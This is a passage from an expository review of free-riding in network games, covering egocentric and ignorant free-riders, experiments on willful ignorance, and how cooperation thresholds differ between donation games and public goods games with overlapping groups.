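The agent in this example is not yet a free-rider, because it gets nothing from its neighbours while it is inactive. Battigalli and colleagues also consider a version in which every agent, active or not, benefits from the total activity of the others. An inactive agent then free-rides on that benefit. It observes the benefit exactly but learns nothing about what its own contribution would bring.

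Experimenting also becomes less informative. If the agent gives 0.1, its payoff is 0.05 higher than it expected, but it can attribute this to the others being more active that round. Players had the same difficulty with the black box.

The trap can spread through a network. In one of Battigalli and colleagues' examples, four agents, each with α = 0.1, are linked so that one agent's activity can raise the value of another's. In the only Nash equilibrium, all four contribute, for a total of 0.55. But there are 16 self-confirming equilibria, one for every possible set of active agents, including none. If one particular agent wrongly stays inactive, two others respond by contributing less, and the total falls to 0.36. Those two have correct beliefs, yet their cuts account for about a third of the loss.

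In the model's learning process, inactive agents never become active again, so their number can never fall. In another example, all four agents start active, but one drops out after two rounds because of its beliefs, and the other three reach a stable state without it. If activity instead lowers the value of neighbours' activity, the remaining agents may do more when one drops out, as the leaves of the star did in Bramoullé and Kranton's model.

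Wrong beliefs can raise contributions too. Battigalli and colleagues describe three agents in a line who each believe that all three are linked to one another. The agents at the ends mistake part of the general benefit for a return on their own activity, so they do more. This raises the general benefit, which seems to confirm their belief. Each agent ends up contributing more than ten times as much as in the Nash equilibrium.

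An oversimplified picture of the network need not do harm if agents get feedback regardless of what they do. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies agents who always observe the combined effect of their neighbours, with some noise. Agents who treat this effect as a fixed background, and don't think about neighbours at all, still reach the Nash equilibrium because they estimate the size of the effect correctly. Zhu and Han add that agents who pay attention to only some of their neighbours reach a different outcome. Their equations seem to contradict this, since an agent that fits its estimate to the total effect will respond to the true total whichever neighbours it has in mind.

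Agents who plan in advance and never update are much more exposed to errors in their model of the network. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proves that when such agents have slightly different models of a network, the gap between their expected and actual costs can be arbitrarily large. This risk is greatest where effects return to their source almost undiminished, for example around a ring with link strengths close to 1.

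### Underestimating other people

People can fully understand the payoffs and still misjudge whether others will cooperate. *Homo cooperans*, which Armin Falk, Teodora Boneva and colleagues published in *Science* in June 2026, is the largest study of this. They ran a two-player cooperation experiment for real money with 101,123 people in 125 countries, using samples that represent the world's population. About two-thirds chose to cooperate. People's beliefs about others' cooperation, their preferences and their views of what one ought to do all strongly influenced their choices. Globally, people underestimated how willing others were to cooperate, and giving them information about this increased cooperation.

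Some of the people who defected were therefore probably conditional cooperators with mistaken expectations about their partner. They differ from the confused players in the laboratory, who misunderstood the rules, and from egocentric free-riders, who would defect whatever they expected their partner to do.

This finding seems to conflict with the usual account of why cooperation erodes, in which conditional cooperators start out too optimistic and become disappointed. If people start out too pessimistic, experience should at first encourage them. The two findings can both be true, because choosing once whether to cooperate with a stranger is very different from dividing tokens in a group over ten rounds.

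Pessimism can also persist because it leads to the behaviour it predicts. Suppose two neighbours would each cooperate if they expected the other to, but both expect defection. Both defect, so their predictions are correct, and neither discovers that they were wrong about how the other would have acted with more hopeful expectations. *Homo cooperans* did not test for this, because its participants were not neighbours in a lasting network. But the success of the information treatment suggests that some pessimists would cooperate if they learned what other people are like.

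## Does it matter why a free-rider defects?

Egocentric and ignorant free-riders do the same damage as long as they contribute nothing, so their reason for defecting can matter only if it changes what happens next. It may affect what would get them to start contributing, or neighbours may treat someone who meant to exploit them more harshly than someone who didn't understand. If neither is true, we can predict cooperation on the network without knowing why anyone defects.

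### What would make each kind contribute

In the group of five with a factor of 3, contributing a unit costs the giver 0.4 and brings the others 2.4. An egocentric free-rider knows both figures. Suppose that three ignorant free-riders each lack one fact:

- **Own cost:** this player forgets its own share of the pool and thinks a unit costs it 1. It would give up 0.5 to bring the others 2.4.
- **Harm:** this player doesn't know that the others gain anything from its contribution.
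- **Later loss:** this player is selfish and doesn't realise that the others will stop contributing if it doesn't contribute.

| Free-rider | The factor rises from 3 to 4 | Learns the missing fact | Sees a better-paid cooperator | Others cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | no change | nothing to learn | no change | contributes if that brings them back |
| Ignorant of own cost | no change | contributes | may copy | contributes if that brings them back |
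| Ignorant of harm | no change | contributes if it cares enough | may copy | may not understand why |
| Ignorant of later loss | no change | contributes if more rounds are likely | may copy | learns the missing fact |

Raising the return does surprisingly little to make free-riders contribute. With a factor of 4, contributing a unit still costs the giver 0.2, so the egocentric player keeps it and would switch only above 5, where contributing makes money. The players who don't know about the harm or the later loss also look only at their immediate payoff, so they switch at the same point. The player who overestimates its own cost needs a factor of 6, because it would want the others to gain 4.8 before giving up what it believes is a full unit. Between 5 and 6, it therefore refuses contributions that would make it richer.

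Learning about the harm helps only if the player values others' payoffs at more than a sixth of its own. Otherwise the player keeps free-riding, but now as an egocentric free-rider. Learning the private cost can also turn an ignorant free-rider into an egocentric one. Someone who has never contributed because they never thought about the pool may learn that each unit costs them 0.4, which gives them a selfish reason not to contribute. They contribute nothing before or after, so the change can't be seen in their contributions.

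If one defection would permanently end the others' contributions, a selfish player who learns this should contribute as long as the chance of another round is always above one in six. Raising the factor to 4 lowers this threshold to one in sixteen, so the higher return, which had no effect on its own, makes this information more effective.

A free-rider may earn less by contributing even when it sees a contributor earning more. Suppose a free-rider with one contributing groupmate earns 0.6 and sees a contributor in a fully cooperative group earning 2. An egocentric free-rider understands that the contributor earns more because of its groupmates, and that it would earn only 0.2 if it switched. An ignorant free-rider may copy the contributor, as defectors do in most models of network reciprocity, but may stop contributing when its income falls.

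Cutting off a free-rider is the response that depends least on why it defects. A free-rider among four contributors receives 2.4. If all four stop contributing and will resume only if it contributes, it gets 0 by defecting and 2 by contributing. Even the player who thinks a unit costs 1 expects to gain 1.4 by contributing. The exception is a player who doesn't know that anyone gained from its contributions, since it may not understand why the others stopped. For that player, an explanation may matter as much as the exclusion.

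### Free-riders who never change

In *The emergence of altruism as a social norm*, Pereda, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2017) simulated a free-rider who responds to none of these changes. Their 1,000 agents play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Each round pairs the agents at random, so there is no network.

When an agent receives a donation, it moves its own future donation part of the way towards that amount. The habituation rate, h, sets how far. With h = 0.5, an agent that was giving 40% of the money and then receives nothing will give 20% next time. The agent also adjusts what it expects to receive, and when it divides the money it always keeps at least the amount it expects.

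Without free-riders, the average donation settled at 37%. With a single agent who always gave nothing, it fell to 6%, averaged over the main range of settings. Nearly everyone ended up giving nothing, except when habituation was low. Agents who always gave a fixed positive amount pulled the others towards that amount about as strongly. So donations collapse because the free-rider never changes its donation, whatever its motive, much as a fixed free-rider pulls everyone down in the averaging model.

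The decline is very slow, however. Each round, the free-rider has a 50% chance of dividing the money, and when it does, it affects only one other agent. With h = 0.5, average giving should therefore fall by about 0.025% a round. At that rate it would halve roughly every 2,800 rounds, and few human groups play for nearly that long.

The same calculation suggests that agents with low habituation, the exception, may not have had time to stop giving. Pereda and colleagues instead think that these agents keep giving because the free-rider influences them less. With h = 0.2, donations would halve about every 6,900 rounds, and the simulations could stop soon after round 10,000 if the average was changing slowly enough. Averaged over the main settings, the calculation gives about 5% after 10,000 rounds, close to the 6% in the simulations.

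How long a free-rider remains ignorant can therefore matter a great deal. An ignorant free-rider who never learns does as much damage as an egocentric one. But if the free-rider in this model started to adapt like everyone else after 100 rounds, it would have reduced average giving by only about 2.5%, and the decline would stop there.

It is hard to tell how many real free-riders are this obstinate. The Honduran free-riders in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* barely responded to their groupmates' contributions, but they received no new information about costs or benefits during the game, so their steady contributions of zero don't show how they would have responded to it.

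### Free-riders who calculate

Best responders, who most resemble egocentric free-riders, always defect in the donation game. But a higher benefit can change their behaviour in a milder dilemma, and Takesue tests this in a snowdrift game with a third option, the "individual solution".

An example would be a household that can share the cost of a well, leave a neighbour to pay for it, or buy its own water tank. Against each neighbour, the payoffs are:

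| Choice | If the neighbour cooperates | If the neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − 1 | b − 2 |
| Free-ride | b | 0 |
| Individual solution | b − s | b − s |

The individual solution costs s, between 1 and 2, which is more than sharing but less than paying for everything alone. Agents mostly choose their best response, but they occasionally make mistakes or change at random.

If nobody nearby cooperates, the individual solution gives the highest payoff. Cooperation can therefore spread only if an agent with one cooperating neighbour would cooperate. With four neighbours, that agent would get 4b − 7 by cooperating, b by free-riding and 4(b − s) from the individual solution. It cooperates if b is above 7/3 and s is above 7/4. For example, with b = 2.5 and s = 1.8, the three payoffs are 3, 2.5 and 2.8. If b falls to 2.2, the payoffs are 1.8, 2.2 and 1.6, so the agent free-rides.

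The same calculation for other neighbourhood sizes gives:

| Neighbours | b must be above | s must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.88 |

Small neighbourhoods therefore let cooperation survive when the individual solution has a fairly low cost, but only if cooperation brings a large benefit. Takesue's simulations of 10,000 agents largely matched these thresholds when agents always chose the best response. Cooperation also appeared in a well-mixed population at b = 2.25, which is too low for cooperation among agents with two or four neighbours.

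In earlier simulations of this game by Takesue, networks widened the range in which cooperators survived when agents copied successful neighbours instead of calculating. So the way free-riders decide can determine whether a network helps or hinders cooperation. This is the clearest evidence from these models that the difference between free-riders matters, although it compares whole populations that use one rule or the other, not two kinds of free-rider in the same population.

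### People who choose not to know

Disclosure works only if people take in the information, and many avoid it. In the best-known experiment on this, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, offered participants a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. Their choice also determined whether another participant received $1 or $5:

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
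| Take $6 | other gets $1 | other gets $5 |
| Take $5 | other gets $5 | other gets $1 |

Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74% of participants gave up the dollar when they knew that their interests conflicted. In another version, participants knew only that the two cases were equally likely, but could click a button to find out for free which one applied. In that version, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took the $6.

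The selfish step is refusing to look, not taking the $6 afterwards. Someone who hasn't looked would give up a dollar by taking $5 instead, with no expected benefit to the other person, who gets $3 on average either way. Someone who looks and then does what is best for the other person gives up 50 cents on average and raises that person's average payoff from $3 to $5.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the original findings in a double-blind experiment. Spiekermann mentions a kinder interpretation, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help.

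*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided learning how their choices affected others, and the chance to avoid this information reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. Linh Vu, the lead author, puts the rate of altruistic choices at 55% with full information and 39% when people could remain ignorant.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many avoiders would have acted differently if they had known. If people who look behave as they would if someone had told them the facts, the whole fall of 16 points comes from the 40% who don't look, so about two in five of them would have been generous if informed. Most of the rest would have been selfish anyway. A group of deliberately ignorant free-riders may therefore include both people who would act differently if informed and people who behave like egocentric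 free-riders.

The estimate is approximate because one group of people took part with the information and a different group took part without it. The British Psychological Society (BPS) notes that all the studies had this limitation and that most participants came from Germany and the United States.

In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that the share of avoiders also varies a lot, from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies that used versions of the game. Time pressure raised the rate, and cheaper information lowered it. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. A few people avoid information so that knowing the cost of being generous won't tempt them to be selfish.

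People sometimes avoid information for reasons other than wanting an excuse. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this with 4,626 participants. In their control condition, the decider's own payoff went to a third person, so the decider had no selfish choice to excuse. Many people still avoided the information. From the difference between conditions, Exley and Kessler attribute at most 19–34% of the avoidance seen when deciders' own payoffs were at stake to people protecting their image. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a wish not to choose between two people's interests. Much of what looks like deliberate ignorance may therefore be closer to ordinary ignorance.

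Some people would keep their self-serving beliefs even if they knew all the payoffs. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist Konow in which the two members of each pair stuffed the same number of envelopes, but one was paid more per envelope for no good reason. The better-paid member then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. When these people later divided money between two strangers in the same positions, 39% of those with consistent choices favoured the better-paid stranger. A control group who had made no earlier choice for themselves divided the money equally. People who have persuaded themselves of a convenient view of fairness already know the facts, so repeating them is unlikely to change what they do.

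Each of these experiments involves a single decision about someone else's money. They show how people handle unwelcome information, but not whether a free-rider who avoids it would keep defecting as neighbours cooperate less over many rounds.

### Whether neighbours judge the act or the reason

Neighbours can protect cooperation by responding only to what a player does, without knowing the player's motives. In *Facilitators on networks reveal optimal interplay between information exchange and reciprocity*, Szolnoki, Perc and Mobilia (2014) added fixed agents, called facilitators, who cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The other players copy more successful neighbours using the Fermi rule, but nobody copies a facilitator.

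In a donation game, a cooperator loses c in every encounter, but only a cooperator receives b from a facilitator. In a large well-mixed population, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors if b/c is above 1 divided by the share of facilitators, which is 20 when that share is 5%. On a random network where everyone has four neighbours, the published thresholds imply that cooperators can survive beside defectors with the same share of facilitators once b/c is above about 7.7.

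Facilitators also stop successful strategies from spreading when their share exceeds about 40%, and some defectors then survive even where there is no dilemma. The best arrangement Szolnoki and colleagues found was a small number of facilitators on the main hubs of a scale-free network. The defectors don't need to learn why they receive nothing, because lower earnings alone make them likely to copy someone else.

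Responding only to the act is risky when actions don't always match intentions. *Beliefs and Cooperation* describes a public goods model in which people who try to contribute sometimes fail, and people who try to withhold sometimes contribute by mistake. If 90% of people try to contribute and each kind of attempt fails 5% of the time, 14% will appear to give nothing. About a third of those will have tried to contribute, so neighbours who punish everyone who appears to give nothing will punish many cooperators.

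*Ignorance is bliss, but for whom?* (2016) shows how this kind of mistake can spread. Its simulations place defectors and two kinds of cooperator on random networks where each agent has 3, 10 or 99 neighbours. Conditional cooperators refuse to help anyone they know to have a bad reputation, while "ignorant" cooperators ignore reputations and help everyone. An agent gets a bad reputation for refusing to help, even if it refused to help a defector, so one defector can start a chain of refusals among conditional cooperators. Ignorant cooperators break the chain because they never refuse, and others can restore their reputations by helping them.

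The researchers made a fifth of the initial cooperators unconditional and compared the results across 162 combinations of settings. This significantly reduced the number of defectors in 69 combinations, significantly increased it in 13, and made no clear difference in the other 80. The benefit b mattered most, with c fixed at 1. With b = 10, unconditional cooperators reduced defection in two-thirds of cases and never significantly increased it. With b = 2 and 10% cooperators at the start, they either made no clear difference or increased defection.

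The advantage disappeared when agents acted against their intentions or misread reputations 5% of the time. It also disappeared under a fairer reputation rule, in which refusing to help an agent with a bad reputation doesn't harm one's own. Unconditional cooperators then either had no effect or made defection more common. So they help mainly by repairing the damage caused when a reputation rule ignores why an agent refused to help. Under such a rule, teaching them to use reputations could reduce cooperation.

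There is less evidence on how people judge someone who free-rides without knowing the harm. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber as evidence that ignorance can partly protect people from blame, even when they could have learned the facts. If that is also true on networks, neighbours may keep contributing longer beside an ignorant free-rider than beside an egocentric one. This would spare people who made an honest mistake, but it could prolong the losses.

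Leniency also gives egocentric free-riders a reason to look innocent. Spiekermann describes a newspaper experiment by Ockenfels and Werner in which 701 people decided how to divide either €1,000 or €3,000. When the recipient wouldn't learn which sum was available, 7.6% of people gave €500 out of €3,000, which would look like half of the smaller sum. When the recipient would find out, only 2.6% did. Few people hid the larger sum this way, but the difference shows that some care more about appearing fair than being fair. Neighbours who excuse ignorance therefore need some way to check that it is real.

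### A direct comparison

No study appears to have compared egocentric and ignorant free-riders on the same network. An experiment could compare them in groups of 24 people, each with four neighbours, over 20 rounds. Each token a player gives would cost them 0.4 and bring each neighbour 0.6, the same amounts as in the five-player example.

The experimenters would randomly vary what players know. Some would know everything, while others would lack reliable information about their own cost, the benefit to neighbours, or how neighbours respond to past contributions. Moradi and Nesterov (2017) use a related method in a dictator game, where they vary which payoff they hide and when players can reveal it. To avoid lying, the experimenters could give players a range that contains the true figure.

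After ten rounds, the experimenters would either raise the return, disclose the missing fact, show players a better-paid cooperator, or let neighbours cut links. Some groups would continue unchanged for comparison. In other groups, neighbours would also see whether a player who gave nothing had known about the harm. This would test whether neighbours respond differently to two free-riders who have the same record but differ in what they knew.

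Simply comparing the players who gave nothing would be misleading, because those who knew the harm are probably more selfish on average than those who didn't. The experimenters would need to measure beforehand how much each player would give up for others, and compare players with similar answers. They should also track contributions two and three links away from each free-rider. Someone who starts contributing in round 11 may find that their neighbours have already stopped.

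## Do results from the prisoner's dilemma hold for public goods games?

Most of the theory of network reciprocity uses the donation game, in which a cooperator helps only its neighbours. Many real free-rider problems involve groups, and most people belong to several at once. In a single isolated group, a contribution to a linear public good has the same effect as a set of donations. Overlapping groups spread a contribution beyond the contributor's neighbours, so only some of the donation game results carry over.

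### Where a contribution goes

In the usual model, each player organises a group consisting of itself and its neighbours. A player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups, its own and each neighbour's, and a cooperator contributes to all of them.

Suppose everyone has four neighbours, the network branches like a tree, and r = 3. A cooperator contributes one unit to each of its five groups. Each unit grows to 3, so every member of that group receives 0.6.

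| Who benefits | How many | Groups shared with the contributor | Gain each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Neighbours' other neighbours | 12 | 1 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

The contributor puts in 5 and gets 3 back, so it loses 2 while the others together gain 12. On a square lattice, some second neighbours share two groups with the contributor and others share one, but the totals are the same.

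These costs and benefits would favour cooperation in a donation game, where all 12 units would go to the four neighbours. Each neighbour would gain 3 at a cost of 0.5, so b/c would be 6, above the threshold of 4 under death-birth updating. In the overlapping groups, r = 3 is too low to favour cooperation because 7.2 of the 12 units go to players two steps away, who compete with the cooperator for an empty site.

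Something similar happens to microbes that release a useful chemical. *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* (Allen, Gore and Nowak, 2013) found that whether cooperation succeeds depends on the benefit, the cost, how much of the chemical the producer keeps and how much reaches its neighbours. In the example above, the producer keeps 20% and its neighbours get 32%.

### Deriving the threshold

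The threshold for the group game follows from the same comparison as the b/c rule, between a cooperator and a defector competing for an empty site. The derivation assumes death-birth updating, weak selection, a large population and no triangles, meaning that a player's neighbours are not linked to each other. With four neighbours each, the cooperator's advantage has three parts:

- **Its own contributions.** The cooperator pays 5 and gets r back, so this part is r − 5.
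- **Its neighbours' contributions.** Clustering gives the cooperator on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That neighbour's contributions reach it through two groups, which adds 2r/5.
- **Its second neighbours' contributions.** These add nothing, because two effects cancel.

The defector has the cooperator as a second neighbour, which gives the defector one extra contribution. Each of the two has nine second neighbours, not counting the players around the empty site. The probability that a neighbour cooperates is 1/3 higher, in absolute terms, for a cooperator than for a defector, and for second neighbours the difference shrinks to 1/9. The cooperator's nine second neighbours therefore include, on average, one more cooperator than the defector's nine, which exactly cancels the defector's extra contribution.

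The total advantage is 1.4r − 5, which is −0.8 at r = 3 and 0.6 at r = 4. It becomes positive at r = 25/7, or about 3.57. For k neighbours the same steps give r − (k + 1) + 2r/(k + 1), so selection favours cooperation if

r > (k + 1)² / (k + 3)

When r is between 3.57 and 5, selection favours cooperation on the network even though each player would earn more by free-riding. In an isolated group of five, the threshold is 5. The network therefore helps cooperation, but less than it would if only neighbours benefited. In that case, one more cooperating neighbour would be worth r, and the threshold would be 2.5.

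Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) offer a way to check this in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*. They trace each player's strategy back to the neighbour the player copied, then to the neighbour that one copied, and so on. Each line of ancestors is a random walk, and two players tend to have the same strategy if their walks meet quickly. Let tₙ be the average meeting time for players at the two ends of an n-step random walk. In the donation game, the threshold for b/c is t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

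On a large network with four neighbours each and no triangles, the times are in the ratio 1, 1, 1.25 and 1.25, which gives the familiar threshold of 4. In the group game, the same times give a cost of 5t₂ = 5 and extra receipts of

(r/5) × [t₂ + 8(t₃ − t₁) + 16(t₄ − t₂)] = (r/5) × (1 + 2 + 4) = 1.4r

The factors 1, 8 and 16 count the walks of zero, one and two steps that link a player to the contributions it shares in. The threshold is again 25/7.

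Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, derived the same value with a related method. Their formula also covers small populations, where cooperation is harder. The threshold rises to 4.6 on a lattice of 25 players but is only 3.62 on one of 400. Su, Wang and Stanley (2018), in *Understanding spatial public goods games on three-layer networks*, also worked on the theory of this game. Wang and Su's (2026) more general theory, in *Public goods games on any population structure*, agrees with earlier results for lattices.

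### When contributing pays for itself

Wang and Su's theory suggests that networks support cooperation much more readily in the public goods game than in the donation game. They examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players under the Fermi rule (also called pairwise comparison). No network supported cooperation in the donation game. In the public goods game, every network except the complete graphs supported it if r was high enough, and the required r was at most 30 on 98.64% of networks.

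But in a population of eight, a threshold of 30 doesn't involve a dilemma. No group can have more than eight members, so once r is above 8, the marginal return on a contribution exceeds 1 in every group and there is no free-rider problem. In the donation game, by contrast, a cooperator never gets back any of its own gift. The count therefore doesn't show how many networks support cooperation in a real dilemma.

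The table compares thresholds in large populations under death-birth updating. In a ceiling fan, pairs of linked players all connect to one central hub. The last column adds the calculated point above which a lattice player, or a player outside the hubs, earns more by contributing, whatever the others do.

| Network | Donation game: b/c above | Public goods game: r above | Contributing pays for itself: r above |
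|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, 4 neighbours | 4 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Square lattice, 8 neighbours | 8 | 5.79 | 9 |
| Star | never | 4 | 4 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 | 1.82 | 4 |
| Ceiling fan | 8 | 3.38 | 4.5 |

The star seems to show the most striking difference between the games. In the donation game, the leaves compete to spread their strategy to the hub, but they all receive the same benefit from it, so cooperating only puts a leaf at a disadvantage. In the public goods game, each leaf belongs to the hub's group and to its own two-member group. A cooperating leaf contributes 2 units and gets r/2 back from the smaller group. On a large star it gets almost nothing back from the hub's group, so it recovers its contribution at r = 4. Selection starts to favour cooperation at the same value, so the star supports cooperation only once the leaves no longer face a dilemma.

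On the other networks in the table, selection favours cooperation even when these players would gain by free-riding. Two joined stars are the clearest case, where the threshold is less than half the value at which a leaf would contribute for its own benefit.

The update rule matters in both games. With four neighbours in a large population, the thresholds are:

| Update rule | Donation game: b/c above | Public goods game: r above |
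|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 4 | 3.57 |
| Imitation, where a player may keep its own strategy | 6 | 3.95 |
| Pairwise comparison | never | 5 |

Under pairwise comparison, as under birth-death updating, a cooperator competes with its direct neighbour, so only the return on its own contributions affects the outcome. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, note that the condition for cooperation, r > k + 1, is the same as in a well-mixed population, so the network does not help cooperators.

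Selection can oppose contributing even when it would raise the contributor's own payoff. By Wang and Szolnoki's formula, pairwise comparison on a lattice of 25 players favors cooperation only when r exceeds 6, although contributors get back at least what they put in once r reaches 5. On a complete graph, selection never favors cooperation, however large r is. Everyone receives the same share of the same pools, so defectors always earn more than cooperators, and players who copy the higher earner keep defecting. When r is large, they are free-riding in ignorance, since each would earn more by contributing.

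Real networks raise the same difficulty. Wang and Su analysed an alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea, with about 7.25 links per tribe, and found thresholds for r between 1.83 and 2.33 times that number, depending on the update rule and how payoffs are added up. These thresholds are all above 13, while an average group has about eight members. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such societies, but their results support a stronger conclusion.

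### Triangles and types of lattice

Triangles make no difference to the donation game's threshold if everyone has the same number of neighbours, but they lower the threshold in the group game. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, measured them with the clustering coefficient C, which is 0 when none of a player's neighbours are linked and 1 when all of them are. For a large population under death-birth updating, their formula becomes

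r > (k + 1)² / (k + 3 + (k − 1)C)

With four neighbours and C = 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.57 to 2.94. Linked neighbours share more groups, so more of the benefit stays close to the contributor. For the same reason, the lattice with eight neighbours has a threshold of 5.79, compared with 7.36 if it had no triangles.

Simulations by Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó in 2009 seem to show the opposite. In pairwise games, the type of lattice changed how random errors in copying affected cooperation. In larger groups this difference disappeared, which they attributed to shared group membership linking players who are not neighbours. The two findings can both be right because they concern different update rules. Triangles matter under death-birth updating, but the simulations used a form of pairwise comparison. Under weak selection, the threshold for that rule depends on group size and population size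 but not on triangles.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also asked how much attention players should pay to their own payoffs. In the donation game, cooperation does best when players ignore their own payoffs and compare only those of their neighbours. In the group game, the opposite can be true on networks with few triangles. Their formula limits this reversal to small populations. For example, when each player has four neighbours, it cannot happen with more than ten players.

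### Hubs and the cost of belonging to many groups

Scale-free networks help cooperation in the donation game mainly because a cooperating hub can earn a lot. In the public goods game, the effect depends on whether a player contributes a full unit to every group (a fixed cost per group) or divides one unit among them (a fixed cost per person). Santos, Santos and Pacheco compared the two rules in 2008. According to the review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), a fixed cost per person greatly increases cooperation on scale-free networks, while a fixed cost per group weakens the effect.

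An example shows why. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, everyone else has four, half of the other players cooperate, and r = 3. The hub belongs to 50 groups of five and one group of 51. Its total payoff is:

| | One unit per group | One unit per person |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting hub | 61.5 | 12.3 |
| Cooperating hub | 40.5 | 11.9 |

If the hub pays per group, it contributes 51 units to cooperate, which reduces its income by a third. If it pays per person, cooperating reduces its income by only 3%. The defecting hub's small lead soon disappears if its neighbours copy it.

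The right rule depends on the situation. A fixed cost per person suits someone who divides a limited number of free hours among several clubs. A cost per group suits someone who pays a full membership fee to each club, and in that case the donation game's result about hubs carries over less well.

In this model, a hub belongs to many groups and also organises a very large one, so the effects of the number of groups and their size are hard to separate. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) separates them by keeping groups similar in size while letting some people belong to many more groups than others. It considers both ways of charging the cost.

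### Refusing to pay for a free-rider

When people interact in pairs, a cooperator can refuse to help a free-rider and keep helping its other partners. In a group, refusing to contribute affects everyone. In a group of four contributors and one free-rider with r = 3, a contributor who stops gains 0.4 and reduces the payoff of each of the other four members by 0.6. Three of those four are contributors, so only a quarter of the damage falls on the free-rider.

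The difference matters less in the standard network version of the donation game, where a cooperator must also help either all its neighbours or none. But it means that strategies that depend on selective refusal, such as the facilitators' strategy in the previous section, can't be used directly.

Fines can restore the missing precision. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki added players who contribute and also pay to fine each defector in their groups. Ordinary cooperators then free-ride on the punishers, since they benefit from less defection without paying for it. With four neighbours each, r = 3 and a cost of 0.7 for every fine, their formulas for pairwise comparison give three ranges:

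- Below a fine of 0.9, the network makes it harder for punishers and cooperators to win than a well-mixed population would.
- Between 0.9 and about 4.6, the network helps them, but defectors still win from some starting positions.
- Above about 4.6, defectors die out from any starting mixture that includes punishers.

In a well-mixed population, defectors can win from some starting positions no matter how large the fine is. Under this update rule, the network alone does not help cooperators in the basic game, so the improvement must come from combining the network with punishment.

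Punishers can instead pay a fixed 0.7 into a fund that fines every defector in the group. Cooperators who don't pay into the fund earn more than punishers even when there are no defectors left to fine. If the fine is above 2.75, the population cycles as punishers replace defectors, cooperators replace punishers, and defectors replace cooperators. Cooperation and both kinds of free-riding last, but none settles at a steady level.

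### Changing groups and varying returns

Defining a group as a player and its neighbours has an odd consequence, since two people with no link between them can end up in the same group. A hypergraph avoids this by listing the groups directly. Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, put agents into random groups of equal size and let each group's return depend on its past behaviour. After an update, a group moves to, or stays in, a high-return game with probability

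(share of cooperators)^α

With one free-rider in a group of five, this probability is 80% if α = 1 but 51% if α = 3. A free-rider can therefore harm its group in two ways, by withholding its contribution now and by making later contributions worth less. The second harm does not occur in the standard donation game. Wei and colleagues found that cooperation did not change in proportion to α, and that it depended on whether the high-return or the low-return groups were more sensitive to defection.

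Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, let some agents repeatedly choose new groups from among the players near them. This made it easier for cooperation to emerge, but having many such agents hurt cooperation, likely because cooperators who constantly change groups lose the partners who support them. So clusters of cooperators seem to matter in public goods games too, even when some movement between groups is useful.

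Linear returns are a further simplification. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) allowed the factor r to vary with the number of contributors in a well-mixed population. Under weak selection and very rare random changes of strategy, whether selection favours cooperation depends only on the value of r when everyone in the group contributes. In a population of 100 with groups of five, this value must be above about 5.2.

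This surprising result arises because cooperators and defectors in a mixed group receive the same share of the pool. The two types benefit equally from mixed groups, on average, across every possible number of cooperators in the population. Only an all-cooperator group gives its whole return to cooperators.

The effect is small under these assumptions. With a full-group return of 6, a contribution of 1 and a selection strength of 0.01, cooperators make up about 54% of the population in the long run, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence. The result may also not hold on networks, where clustering makes some mixtures of players more common than others. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki note that one number is enough to describe how a network affects a two-player game with two strategies, but a game with k + 1 players can need up to k numbers. In that case, returns at intermediate levels of contribution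 can matter.

Other work on nonlinear games supports part of the older theory. Peña and colleagues found that, under death-birth updating, networks promote cooperation more than well-mixed populations do in a large class of group games. *Threshold game and selection* (2025) studied a nonlinear public good on a lattice, where cooperators did worse as costs rose or the population mixed more. Selection strength also had an unexpected effect, which differed between low and high costs. This effect appeared on the lattice but not in an approximation that left out clusters of cooperators, so formulas for weak selection may be unreliable when payoffs strongly influence what players do.

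### Which findings carry over

| Finding from pairwise games | In public goods games with overlapping groups |
|---|---|
| Clusters can protect cooperators in a real dilemma | Holds under death-birth and imitation updating, for r between the threshold and the group size |
| Having fewer neighbours makes cooperation easier | Holds on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours |
| Best responders always defect | Holds for linear returns if all groups are the same size and r is below that size |
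| Selection never favours cooperation under pairwise comparison | Fails once r is high enough, but on lattices contributing then pays for itself |
| A star cannot support cooperation | Fails above r = 4, where contributing pays for itself for the leaves |
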